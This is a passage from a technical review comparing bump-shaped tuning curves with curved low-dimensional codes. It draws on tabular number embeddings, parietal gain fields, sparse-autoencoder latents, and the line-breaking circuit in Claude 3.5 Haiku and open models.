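*On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko, 2022) compared several ways to encode columns of numbers, such as ages or prices, for networks that make predictions from tables. The comparison used eleven datasets. One of the encodings, called piecewise-linear, divides a column's range into bins and gives each bin one entry. The entry is 0 if the value lies below the bin, 1 if it lies above, and otherwise the fraction of the bin that lies below the value. With three equal bins from 0 to 150, a value of 80 becomes (1, 0.6, 0).

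These entries are ramps that level off, not bumps. However, subtracting the entry for one bin from the entry for the bin before it gives a triangular bump centred on the boundary between them. With a constant added, a weighted sum of the ramps can compute the same functions as a weighted sum of triangular bumps. If this encoding helps a network, the benefit comes from the functions a linear readout can compute from it rather than from bump-shaped units.

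Gorishniy and colleagues also tried sines and cosines with trainable frequencies. Both encodings could improve considerably on conventional linear or ReLU embeddings, and the periodic one did better on average. With a good encoding, simple multilayer networks often performed about as well as models that use attention.

Even a linear embedding helped in some cases. On a dataset of California house prices, it reduced the error of a plain network from 0.495 to 0.475, and adding a ReLU reduced it further to 0.471. A linear embedding followed by the network's first weighted sum is another weighted sum, so it doesn't let the network compute any new functions. The improvement must have come from how the network trained.

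### Number embeddings for language models

Language models usually split long numbers into several tokens. Some researchers instead give each number a single token whose vector encodes its value. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) analysed two such methods and proposed a third.

The first method, xVal, multiplies a learned vector by the number, which puts all numbers along a single direction. Because normalisation interferes with the vector's length, xVal has to scale its inputs to between −5 and 5. This severely limits the range and precision of the numbers it can encode.

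The second method, FoNE, uses sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten. Its vectors have constant length, so normalisation does no harm, and the model can recover each digit by finding the closest match among the codes for 0 to 9. Addition is simple in this code. If one treats each sine-cosine pair as a complex number, the code for a sum is

F(x + y) = F(x) ⊙ F(y)

where ⊙ multiplies matching components. Each component needs only its counterparts in the two inputs, and there is nothing to carry from one digit to the next. Adding a fixed number takes only a rotation, but adding two variable numbers requires products. Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues prove that, when the components have limited precision, each component of the answer depends on several components of both inputs, and that the calculation is equivalent to multiplying two polynomials.

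Their own method, BitTokens, uses the binary floating-point format in which computers store numbers, with separate bits for the sign, the exponent and the significant digits. With it, even small language models learned to solve basic arithmetic problems almost perfectly. The comparison suggests that the best code for a number depends on the operation. None of the three codes is a row of bumps. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) adds that FoNE is not meant to support arithmetic on the embeddings themselves. The experiments test an embedding and a language model together.

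One can also take the encoding from a trained model. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), models trained from scratch on addition were less accurate than pretrained ones, and giving the models trained from scratch just the pretrained number embeddings fixed this. Those embeddings have strong periodic components, though *Convergent Evolution* (2026) proves that such a component does not guarantee that a probe can read the number's remainder modulo that component's period.

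### From supplied codes to learned ones

The experiments with supplied encodings show that a basis can speed up learning and can make it practical to learn functions that would otherwise take too long. They are much weaker evidence that a large trained model needs or uses a bump basis. In most of these experiments the researchers chose the encoding and supplied it at the input, whereas a language model computes a character count in its own early layers and can represent it in any form that training favours.

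The tasks also differ. A network fed raw coordinates learns the fine detail in an image very slowly. Spectral bias is much less of an obstacle to learning whether a line has passed 50 characters, because that function consists mostly of low frequencies.

Changing a network's encoding can also change other properties of the network. *Data-Free Finite-Volume Convolutional Neural Networks for Steady Compressible Euler Flow* (2026) replaced a sinusoidal encoding of position with a learned linear one in a network that simulates gas flowing around a cylinder. The discrepancy from a reference simulation rose from 13.9% to 37.8% for density and from 11.6% to 52.9% for temperature. But the replacement also removed a nonlinearity and a scaling of the features, and the paper concludes that the result does not show that Fourier features are essential.

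In other experiments, the network learned its own code. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, trained networks to answer many yes-or-no questions about the same five continuous variables, each about which side of a random hyperplane the five values lay on. The input was a tangled code with about 190 effective dimensions and about 4% of units active at a time.

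They then fitted a linear readout to the last hidden layer using half of the space of possible values, and tested it on the other half. A code with one direction per variable would pass this test, but local bumps would do badly because the bumps that cover the second half are inactive while the weights are fitted.

When the network was trained on one question, its hidden layer collapsed to a single dimension. With eight questions, a linear classifier was more than 90% accurate in the unseen half. With nine, a linear regression predicted the variables there with an r² above 0.8, although the network had never been trained to report their exact values. The same thing happened when the input consisted of randomly placed Gaussian receptive fields, so the network turned a bump basis into a nearly linear code.

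Johnston and Fusi explain this by the number of dimensions the answers occupy. Answers to many linear questions about five variables are correlated and vary mainly in about five dimensions, so training strengthens a component of the hidden layer with about that many dimensions. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves a related result for networks that accumulate noisy evidence over time. To solve enough linear classification tasks, these networks must encode the best available estimate of the underlying variables.

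The result changed when the questions were highly nonlinear. Johnston and Fusi made each question a lookup table by dividing each variable's range into two or three parts, which gives 32 or 243 cells for five variables, and randomly assigning yes or no to each cell. The answers to different tables are nearly uncorrelated, so each new table requires roughly one more dimension. Networks trained only on such tables did not develop a strongly linear code, which agrees with the rank argument for arbitrary tables.

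Networks trained on both 15 linear questions and more than 45 random tables still had a strongly linear code, with a smaller nonlinear component for the tables. When the boundaries between yes and no curved smoothly, a classifier fitted on one half of the space always did better than chance on the other half, but predictions of the exact values were less reliable.

These experiments suggest that a network whose later layers mostly compare variables with thresholds gains little from keeping a bump basis, even if it receives one. They are less informative about a single character count, because the code was less linear when there were fewer variables. They also do not show whether the extra dimensions for lookup tables were bump-shaped, since the tests measured how well linear readouts generalised.

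### Toy models with points on a circle

Chris Olah and Josh Batson addressed the choice between a curve and separate units more directly in *Feature Manifold Toy Model*, a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2023. They placed a large number of features at equal intervals around a circle. For each example, they chose a random angle θ and a strength m, and activated the feature at angle φ by

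m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| ≤ πℓ/2, and 0 otherwise

The length scale ℓ sets how far the activity spreads around the circle. A small network then had to compress all the features into a few dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU.

As they varied the length scale, they saw what they call emergent discretization, in which the network represents a continuous family of features by discrete units. They suggest that this may be what researchers mean by features. But they describe the results as extremely preliminary, and they saw hints that the discretization at the smallest length scale was a failure of optimisation. The experiment also can't show whether a network that received only an angle would produce bumps, because every input and target is already a bump of activity around the circle.

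A learning rule can favour bumps too. In *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026), a single layer of 100 output neurons learned localised responses that tile a ring. The method constrains the outputs in a way meant to produce such tilings, so the result does not show that predicting text leads to bumps.

In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of network as Olah and Batson but varied the task. Each of 50 points had its own input unit, so the input contained no information about which points were neighbours. The network compressed the points into ten dimensions, and each output unit applied a ReLU to the dot product of two points' hidden vectors.

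When the network only had to reconstruct its input, each output unit responded strongly to its own point and weakly and irregularly to others. When it had to pick which of several points on a circle was closest to a probe, the output units developed broad bumps that fell off roughly linearly with distance. The ten-dimensional hidden vectors of distant points had negative dot products, which the ReLU at the output set to zero, so the bumps appeared there.

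The width of the bumps determines which task the network does well. Nurisso and colleagues derive this for a simplified case in which each bump is flat and covers a fraction b of the circle. With two points to choose from, the probabilities of a correct answer are

identifying which point matches the probe: 1 − b/2

judging which point is closer to the probe: ½ + b − b²

If each bump covers a tenth of the circle, the network identifies points correctly 95% of the time but judges closeness correctly only 59% of the time. If each covers half the circle, both figures are 75%, which is the best possible for closeness. In the trained networks, the bumps formed and then narrowed during training, so identification kept improving after judgements of closeness began to worsen.

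## Tuning curves measured in brains and in language models

Long before anyone trained an SAE, neuroscientists asked whether bump-shaped tuning curves serve as a basis for computing functions. They developed the idea in most detail for the parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into eye and arm movements.

### A bump multiplied by a step

To reach for an object, an animal needs the object's position relative to its body. The eye supplies only the position of the image on the retina, which changes whenever the eye moves. Let r be the horizontal position of the image on the retina and e the direction of gaze, both in degrees. The object's position relative to the head is then approximately r + e.

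*The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes recordings from area 7a of the parietal cortex in monkeys whose heads were held still. Each monkey looked at nine points in turn while a light flashed at the same place on its retina. One cell fired strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. For some cells, the experimenters also mapped responses across the retina at several gaze directions. The peak of the tuning curve stayed at the same retinal position and only its height changed, so they modelled the firing rate as a function of retinal position multiplied by a function of gaze, called a gain field.

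Andersen and Zipser never found a cell that preferred one position relative to the head regardless of gaze direction, so many cells together must represent that position. They trained a small network to compute it from a grid of 100 retinal bumps and four gaze signals, and its hidden units developed gain fields much like those of the recorded cells. However, the network did not produce the peaked gain fields found in about a fifth of the cells.

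Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, proposed that such cells form a basis for functions of r and e. They modelled each cell as a Gaussian bump over retinal position multiplied by a sigmoid of gaze:

h(r, e) = exp(−(r − rᵢ)² / 2σ²) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(e − eⱼ) / T))

Here rᵢ is the bump's centre, eⱼ is the gaze at which the sigmoid reaches one half, and T sets how gradual the sigmoid's rise is. The simulation combined 11 centres with 11 gaze thresholds, giving 121 cells. One weighted sum of the cells produced a bump over the object's position relative to the head, and another produced a bump over its retinal position. On average, both were within 3% of the target.

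The first sum can work by combining pairs of cells that have the same retinal centre but different gaze thresholds. For example, when the gaze is at 12 degrees, an object straight ahead of the head falls at −12 degrees on the retina. Among the cells with bumps centred there, weighting the one with a gaze threshold of 8 by +1 and the one with a threshold of 16 by −1 gives a response that rises and falls around a gaze of 12 degrees. Repeating this for the other retinal centres, with the thresholds shifted to match, gives an output that peaks wherever r + e = 0. For the second sum, the cell with its centre at 0 and a threshold of −40 is nearly enough by itself, because its sigmoid stays between 0.92 and 1 over the simulated gaze range of −20 to 20 degrees.

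The same cells could therefore guide both an arm movement, which needs the position relative to the head or body, and an eye movement, which needs the retinal position. However, the number of cells required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Pouget and Sejnowski note that a network trained for one task, like Andersen and Zipser's, needs far fewer cells.

### How well the recordings fit

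The proposal works only if the cells meet two conditions. First, retinal position and gaze must interact nonlinearly. If the cells merely added the two influences, every weighted sum would have the form u(r) + v(e), which cannot give a bump over r + e. Second, the gain field itself must be nonlinear. If each bump were multiplied by a linear function of gaze, every weighted sum would have the form A(r) + B(r)e. At any fixed retinal position, this sum is a straight line in e, so it cannot rise and then fall.

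Most of the cells tested meet the first requirement. Pouget and Sejnowski report that 43% of the cells fitted multiplication but not addition, and that another 28% seemed to need something more complex. The remaining 29% fitted either a linear or a nonlinear interaction.

The second requirement is harder to check, because about 80% of gain fields looked wholly or partly linear. Nine gaze directions are too few to tell a straight line from the middle of a sigmoid. Pouget and Sejnowski therefore extended the fitted slopes of 174 cells to the point where firing would reach zero. Many cells would stop firing within 40 degrees of straight ahead, which is inside the normal range of eye movements. Since firing rates cannot be negative, those gain fields can't be linear over the whole range. This is an extrapolation, but the gain fields don't need to be full sigmoids, because simulated cells that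 were linear above a threshold worked just as well.

In *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space*, Lehky, Sereno and Sereno (2016) recovered the direction of gaze from model cells with planar, sigmoidal, elliptical or hyperbolic gain fields. Being able to recover a position is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the gain fields. Recovering a position is also much easier than computing an arbitrary function.

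The recordings support the shape claim, and the simulation supports the sufficiency claim. Supporting the use claim directly would require measuring the strengths of the connections from parietal cells to the cells that control movement, but Pouget and Sejnowski fitted them on a computer. They do, however, offer some indirect evidence for this claim. Damage to the parietal cortex often causes hemineglect, in which patients ignore one side of space. If the same cells serve several reference frames, the neglected side should depend on more than one of them, and studies of patients have found neglect relative to both the retina and the surroundings.

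Timing is also a problem. According to *Neural Network Evidence for the Coupling of Presaccadic Visual Remapping*, recordings from a neighbouring parietal area suggest that gain fields do not reflect a new eye position until about 150 milliseconds after the eye has moved. But another group extracted signals from the same area that predicted the eye's position, so the timing remains disputed.

### Mixed selectivity

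In neuroscience, a cell has nonlinear mixed selectivity if it combines several variables nonlinearly. Miller and Fusi (2013) explain why this matters with a task in which an animal sees picture A or B, followed by A′ or B′. A readout cell should respond only to the related pairs, A with A′ and B with B′. If separate cells encode the first and second pictures, no weighted sum of their responses with a threshold can do this, for the same reason that thresholding a sum of separate functions of two numbers cannot test whether the numbers are equal.

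One more cell solves the problem. Let x be 1 if the first picture was A, let y be 1 if the second was A′, and let the new cell's activity z be 1 only if both are true. Then

1 − x − y + 2z

equals 1 for the related pairs and 0 for the other two.

Miller, Fusi and colleagues later studied such cells in the prefrontal cortex. They could decode every aspect of the task from the population, even after eliminating individual cells' selectivity for that aspect. The mixed responses also made the population's activity high-dimensional, meaning that its average patterns for the different task conditions varied in many independent directions. With enough dimensions, a weighted sum can assign any output to any condition, as with the 150-entry tables. The dimensionality collapsed when the animals made errors.

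That result links the code to behaviour, which a tuning curve alone cannot do. But the link is still a correlation, since a lapse of attention could both reduce the dimensionality and cause the error.

It is not clear how widespread these cells are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) found only limited nonlinear selectivity in either area. The cells may serve a purpose other than supporting a linear readout. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) shows that mixed codes also make information more reliable under noise, without assuming a linear readout. On that account, the cells should appear even in tasks where no useful linear readout depends on them.

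A stronger design combines recording with intervention. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) used light to find the areas of cortex that animals needed for a navigation task that required combining a remembered cue with a visible one. Recordings from those areas found cells that mixed the two cues nonlinearly. These results show that the areas matter for the task, but not that later cells take a weighted sum of the mixed responses.

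### Learning from a few examples

Tuning curves can also predict which functions a linear readout will learn quickly. In the theory of Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, everything depends on how similar the population's responses to two stimuli are. For N cells with tuning curves r₁, …, r_N, the similarity of stimuli θ and θ′ is

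K(θ, θ′) = [r₁(θ)r₁(θ′) + … + r_N(θ)r_N(θ′)] / N

This function is called the kernel. Suppose a readout adjusts its weights in small steps until it fits P training examples θ₁, …, θ_P. The function it has learned is then

f(θ) = α₁K(θ₁, θ) + … + α_P K(θ_P, θ)

where the coefficients α depend only on the kernel and the required outputs. The individual tuning curves affect the result only through K.

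Very different tuning curves can have the same kernel. For example, replacing two cells with neighbouring bumps by their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, leaves K unchanged, even though the difference is positive on one side and negative on the other and so is no longer a bump. Bordelon and Pehlevan similarly applied a random rotation to the recorded activity of about 20,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse viewing striped patterns at different angles. The rotation scrambled the tuning curves, but readouts trained on the original and the rotated responses learned identical functions from the same examples.

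The kernel of the recorded responses favours functions that vary slowly with the angle. The theory therefore predicted that a readout would need fewer examples to learn a yes-or-no rule if the answer rarely switches as the angle changes than if it switches often. Readouts trained on the recordings confirmed this, and their error rates closely matched the predicted curves. The readouts ran on a computer, so the experiment shows which rules are easy to learn from the responses of the mouse's cells, but it doesn't test what the mouse's brain learns from them.

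The width of the bumps also affects how well a readout learns from a given number of examples. Bordelon and Pehlevan simulated populations with narrow, intermediate and wide tuning curves, and trained a readout from each to learn a bump-shaped target. With about ten examples, the intermediate width did best and the narrow width did worst, but with many examples the narrow width did best. A recorded tuning width may therefore reflect how much experience the animal has to learn from, as well as the functions it has to learn.

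A rotated code works just as well for a linear readout, but Bordelon and Pehlevan suggest that the brain uses selective cells because this takes less energy. They added to each randomly rotated code the smallest constant rates that kept its firing rates from going negative. The real code needed much less total activity than these rotated codes, though a computer search found a code with the same kernel that needed even less.

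An SAE works under a similar constraint, since its activations cannot be negative and training often penalises their total. In the brain, the constraint applies to the cells that do the computing, whereas researchers impose it on the SAE, a second model, after the network has finished training.

### Bumps on a circle that no network uses

An SAE can learn a family of bump-shaped latents even when its training data doesn't come from a neural network. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath trained SAEs on points drawn from a circle in two dimensions. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent responded to one arc of the circle, and the arcs overlapped. The points came from a formula, so there was no later layer that could have used the bumps.

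The extra latents slightly lowered the training loss because, as explained earlier, a point needs less total activation when a decoder direction lies close to it. Suppose n decoder directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the two nearest to each point reconstruct it exactly. Averaged over the circle, the total activation is

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. It can never fall below 1, so each further latent saves less. The real SAEs accept some reconstruction error, but the same saving rewards them for dividing the circle into shorter arcs.

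When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because features in real networks vary in strength. They got the same result with both kinds of SAE they tried.

The sensitivity of narrow bumps to the radius, described earlier, may explain this. Both kinds of SAE give each latent a fixed threshold, so a latent with a narrow bump at a radius of 1 would have a much wider bump at a radius of 2 and would not activate at 0.5. This obstacle is weaker for SAEs that keep only the largest activations, because doubling the radius roughly doubles all the candidate activations and preserves their order. Even without tiling, a latent that points along one axis responds to half of the circle, so its tuning curve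 over the angle is still a broad bump.

Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether SAEs trained on real networks tile curves in this way. Close tiling should leave many latents with nearly parallel neighbours, but they found few such pairs in SAEs trained on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. They examined the closest pairs in one SAE, and in each the neighbour never activated. They also note that ripples in a curve could change the outcome, but they did not test rippled curves.

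### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues looked at a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE on its residual stream at layer 19, with either 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The types differ in how they enforce sparsity: with a penalty on total activation, with learned thresholds, or with a limit on how many latents can be active. One of them also arranges its latents in nested groups. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve:

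- Capture: a small group of latents spans the curve's dimensions, and the same group is active at every point.
- Shattering: each stretch of the curve has its own latents, with almost no overlap.
- Dilution: the active latents overlap from point to point, but no small group accounts for the entire curve.

Only shattering and dilution count as tiling. Under capture, the latents act as coordinates, so a curve in six dimensions would need about six latents.

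To find out which regime applies, Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance along the curve. Under capture, the reconstruction would stop improving once the number of latents matched the number of dimensions. It kept improving well past that point, so they conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work by the company where many of its authors are based, gives temperature as an example. A latent labelled as cold weather is active at one end of the range, and one labelled as extreme heat is active at the other. Those two latents alone would not require a bend, since two opposite ramps could produce the same pattern.

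The latents for years are more complicated. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 short sentences ending in one of 199 years and plotted the ten most relevant latents of each SAE. In most SAEs, some latents encoded information about the decade and others followed the ones digit, peaking every ten years. Tokenization may partly explain this, because the model splits 1987 into "198" and "7", and the activations came from the last token.

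A latent that peaks every ten years is not a radial basis function of the year, because its weight in a readout is the same for 1914, 1924 and 1934. If a readout has only ones-digit latents and decade latents, its output is u(digit) + v(decade). This is enough to test whether a year is later than 1945, because a year is the sum of its decade and its last digit. But the readout cannot pick out 1914 and 1939 while rejecting 1919 and 1934, because the outputs for the two pairs have the same total. So even latents that together identify every year may not be a basis for arbitrary functions of the year.

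### What SAE bumps are evidence for

The layer that reads a curve might only rotate it, as in the earlier MLP example, or it might look up an unrelated output for each range of values. If the activation vectors are the same in both cases, the same SAE training run gives the same bumps. The latents' tuning curves therefore cannot show whether the network reads bumps.

Recorded neurons are better candidates for a basis than SAE latents. The next cells receive a parietal cell's firing, and each connection can have its own strength. Similarly, the outgoing weights of an MLP layer in a language model directly multiply each neuron's activation. No weight in the network multiplies an SAE latent, and a later layer may not be able to weight the latents separately if their decoder directions span too few dimensions. Still, direct connections don't prove that the bump shape matters. In the mouse recordings,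 a linear readout learned as well from the scrambled tuning curves as from the originals.

SAE bumps are still more than artefacts, because the SAE has to reconstruct the activations. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues analysed explained more than 85% of the variance. An orderly family of latents shows that the activation vector changes systematically with the variable, usually along a curved path. The latents for the character count show this whether or not any component reads them individually.

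Comparing different SAEs helps separate the structure of the activations from the effects of SAE design. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions matched only weakly across SAEs, but that the latents' joint activity for inputs on a particular curve was highly consistent. The type of SAE also affected where one latent gave way to the next. For the days of the week, SAEs that keep only the largest activations divided the space by angle, while those with a penalty on total activation divided it along straight boundaries. These comparisons suggest that the curve is more likely than any single set of bumps to be a property of the network.

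## Counting, comparing and thresholding in line-breaking language models

Finding out how a network reads a curve requires tracing a computation from the variable to the output. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model compares the count with the line width and breaks the line at a threshold.

### The line-breaking task

Emails, source code and scanned court rulings often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. The tokens don't include character counts and the text doesn't specify the width, so the model has to work out both.

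In the study's main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The likely next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its leading space and full stop, so the correct next token is a newline. In a companion prompt the next word is "tin", which fits, and Haiku writes it.

To test Haiku systematically, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicts newlines in the right places with high probability. An attribution graph, which shows how latents raise or lower each other's activations on one prompt, suggested that Haiku first works out the character count and the line width, then combines them to estimate the characters remaining, and finally compares that estimate with the length of the next word.

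### Building the count from attention heads

Each token's initial vector contains information about its length, and attention heads in the first layer add these lengths up. Each head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its estimate of the line's character count is low while it attends to the newline and higher afterward, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. For example, one head attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight. At four characters per token, its estimate rises from about 16 to between 32 and 48.

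The output of each first-layer head moves along a nearly straight line, but the outputs of different heads change over different parts of the text line, so their sum follows a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

The sum is the curve described at the start of this report. It bends through six dimensions, but a linear probe can still read the count from it. The typical error in reading the exact count is 5 characters, which is consistent with how broad the ten latents' ranges are.

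The count depends on attention to the newline, so text that draws attention away from it can disrupt the count. In code diffs, the string "@@" marks a place where a new count might start, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt while keeping the line length the same. This disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. They tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction, but several code delimiters disrupted it badly. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

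### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues used two interventions to test whether later layers use the curve. In the first, they set the leading components of the average count vectors to zero at one early layer. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. Zeroing the leading components raised the model's loss a lot when the next token was a newline and hardly at all otherwise.

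The second intervention changed the count that Haiku perceived in the aluminum prompt. If μ(c) is the average activation vector at a count of c, the replacement is

h_new = h − μ(42) + μ(c)

They applied this intervention at three neighbouring early layers and also adjusted the previous token, whose count is 6 lower. Replacing only the vector's component in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

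Later components therefore read this subspace. But the replacement both moves the vector along the curve and changes the latents' activations, so it can't show which of the two descriptions better fits those components. The weights of the attention heads that read the subspace are more informative.

### How a boundary head compares two curves

Each newline token stores the width of the line it ends, on a second curve with its own family of latents. Gurnee and colleagues call the heads that compare the two curves boundary heads. For a current token with vector h_c and a newline with vector h_k, the attention score is

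(W_Q h_c) · (W_K h_k)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices.

To see what the boundary head's matrices do, the researchers trained one probe for each count and one for each width, and measured the cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors. In the residual stream, each count is most similar to the equal width, but the best similarity is only about 0.25. The count and width curves lie mostly in different directions, so a plain dot product would give a weak signal. After the matrices act on the probes, the best similarity is close to 1, and each count is most similar to slightly larger widths. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

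On a circle, this shift would be a rotation. If each character takes up 2.4 degrees, a 12-degree rotation moves a count of 45 onto a width of 50. The same rotation moves 75 onto 80, so one head can detect an approaching limit at any width. The head attends to the newline when the count is just below the width. Ringing also gives weaker matches at wrong distances, but the softmax largely suppresses them.

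A single direction does not allow such a match, so the boundary head reads a curve. It also needs no separate weight for each pair of ranges.

### Several heads for one distance

A boundary head's attention to the newline rises and then falls as the line fills, so two distances can produce the same attention. For one head, 5 and 17 characters remaining produce the same attention. A symmetric bump centred on 11, for instance, would have the same height at both distances.

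Haiku gets around this by using several heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues analysed, one head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. Another changes most between 10 and 20, and the third between 5 and 15. If r is the number of characters remaining, their combined output is roughly

a₁(r)v₁ + a₂(r)v₂ + a₃(r)v₃

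where aₘ(r) is the attention that head m pays to the newline and vₘ is the direction along which it writes.

The three attention curves are the closest thing to a bump basis in the line-breaking circuit. They overlap and together cover the possible distances. Unlike SAE latents, they are computed by the network and multiplied by its own weights. But the average vectors for characters remaining lie mostly in a plane, so a later linear readout can't weight all three heads independently. The next layer again receives a curve, whose points are evenly spaced although no single head spaces them evenly.

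Gurnee and colleagues repeated both interventions on this plane. Removing it mainly worsened newline prediction. Replacing the average vector for one distance with the average vector for another changed Haiku's newline prediction in the aluminum prompt.

### The decision to break the line

The last step compares the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the next word. At about 90% of the model's depth, the average vectors for these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and trace curves that bend only moderately. The sums of one vector for each quantity form a grid of points, and a plane separates the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, the position relative to this plane predicts newlines with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a token followed by a newline gets a higher score than one that isn't,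 so random guessing would give 0.5. Some of the errors come from Haiku predicting the wrong next word.

A linear readout and a threshold are enough here, with roughly one direction for each quantity. Bumps offer no advantage for this kind of additive comparison, as covered in the earlier section on weighted sums. There is also less need for a strongly bent curve because the range is small: the analysis covered lengths of 1 to 15 characters.

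The researchers constructed the plane from averages as a readout, but Haiku's latents provide evidence that the model makes a similar comparison. One family, the break predictors, activates only when the likely next word is too long for the line. In the aluminum prompt, the strongest inputs to one of these latents are a latent for saying "aluminum" and a latent for the approaching boundary. Another family activates only when the next word just fits, and lowers the probability of a newline. Some break predictors also lower the probability of long words in general, which is useful if the guess about the next word is wrong, because any other word still has to fit.

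### Two descriptions of the same head

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as dual descriptions of one object. The attention score shows how this works. Suppose latents with activations zᵢ(c) and decoder directions dᵢ reconstruct the current token's vector, and latents with activations uⱼ(k) and decoder directions eⱼ reconstruct the newline's. The score is then the sum, over all pairs of latents, of

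zᵢ(c) uⱼ(k) × (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K eⱼ)

Each term is a weighted product of two bumps, which is the general form for computing a table of two variables. With ten latents for each variable, there are 100 weights. The curve description replaces these weights with the single fact that the head shifts one curve relative to the other by a few characters.

This is an example of what Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. The description in terms of latents can be true, up to the reconstruction error, but it breaks a simple operation into many pieces. Two matrices and the decoder directions determine all 100 weights, so the weights are not free parameters of the network.

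The latents were still essential for finding the mechanism. The researchers began with one-dimensional probes and patching but made no progress, because they did not yet know that the count and the width were separate variables, or that the model stored the width on newline tokens. A strong interaction between two latents, one for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters and one for counts of 35 to 50, gave them an early clue.

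The latents also match the curve imperfectly. Three latents respond to nearly the same range, about 20 to 45 characters. One is active at all line widths, one is more active on wide lines, and one is more active when the count is close to the limit. A tuning curve over the count alone does not show these differences, and the second and third latents are not radial basis functions of the count.

### The count in open models

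T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing and the search for latents in open-weight models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best R² of a linear probe | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% |
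| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Model size does not explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 has more parameters than Pythia-410m but places far fewer newlines correctly, and T-Tech suspects that training data matter more. The probe's R² also does not reliably predict performance, since Pythia-410m matches Qwen3-8B on the task despite a clearly lower R².

In Llama-3.1-8B, three dimensions capture 97.1% of the variance in the average vectors, while in Haiku six dimensions capture 95%. The average vectors form a helix that makes about one turn over the length of a line. SAEs trained on Llama and Gemma also contain bump-shaped latents, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters. The peaks of the 20 latents that vary most with position cover almost the entire line.

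The finding that the latents are bump-shaped therefore holds beyond Haiku. But every line in this experiment had the same maximum width, so a latent that is most active at a count of 62 characters might equally well represent 88 characters remaining. T-Tech did not test how later layers use the latents.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, did intervene on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three main dimensions of the count at layer 5 sharply increased the error in where the model placed line breaks. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. They then trained a small set of additional weights in two ways, measuring the average distance between a predicted line break and the correct width:

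| Model | Average error in characters | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained to predict newlines | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only to make the helix more regular | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training the helix alone nearly halved the error, although the training objective did not include the accuracy of the model's predictions. The curve is necessary for Llama to place line breaks, but its precision is not the model's main limitation. When Todd and colleagues copied the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying activations from later layers or from a different low-dimensional subspace recovered much more of the improvement. Training on newlines had also reduced the error the most while barely changing the helix.

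### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined whether other ordered quantities have the same geometry in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They studied four: bracket nesting depth, Python indentation depth, row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number.

For bracket depth and table columns, a single component accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the average vectors. Indentation needed two or three components in the Gemma models. Orders of magnitude needed four or five and showed no clear progression. Among the 20 SAE latents that varied most with a number's magnitude, up to 12 had a distinct peak, but their tuning curves were erratic and did not form an orderly family.

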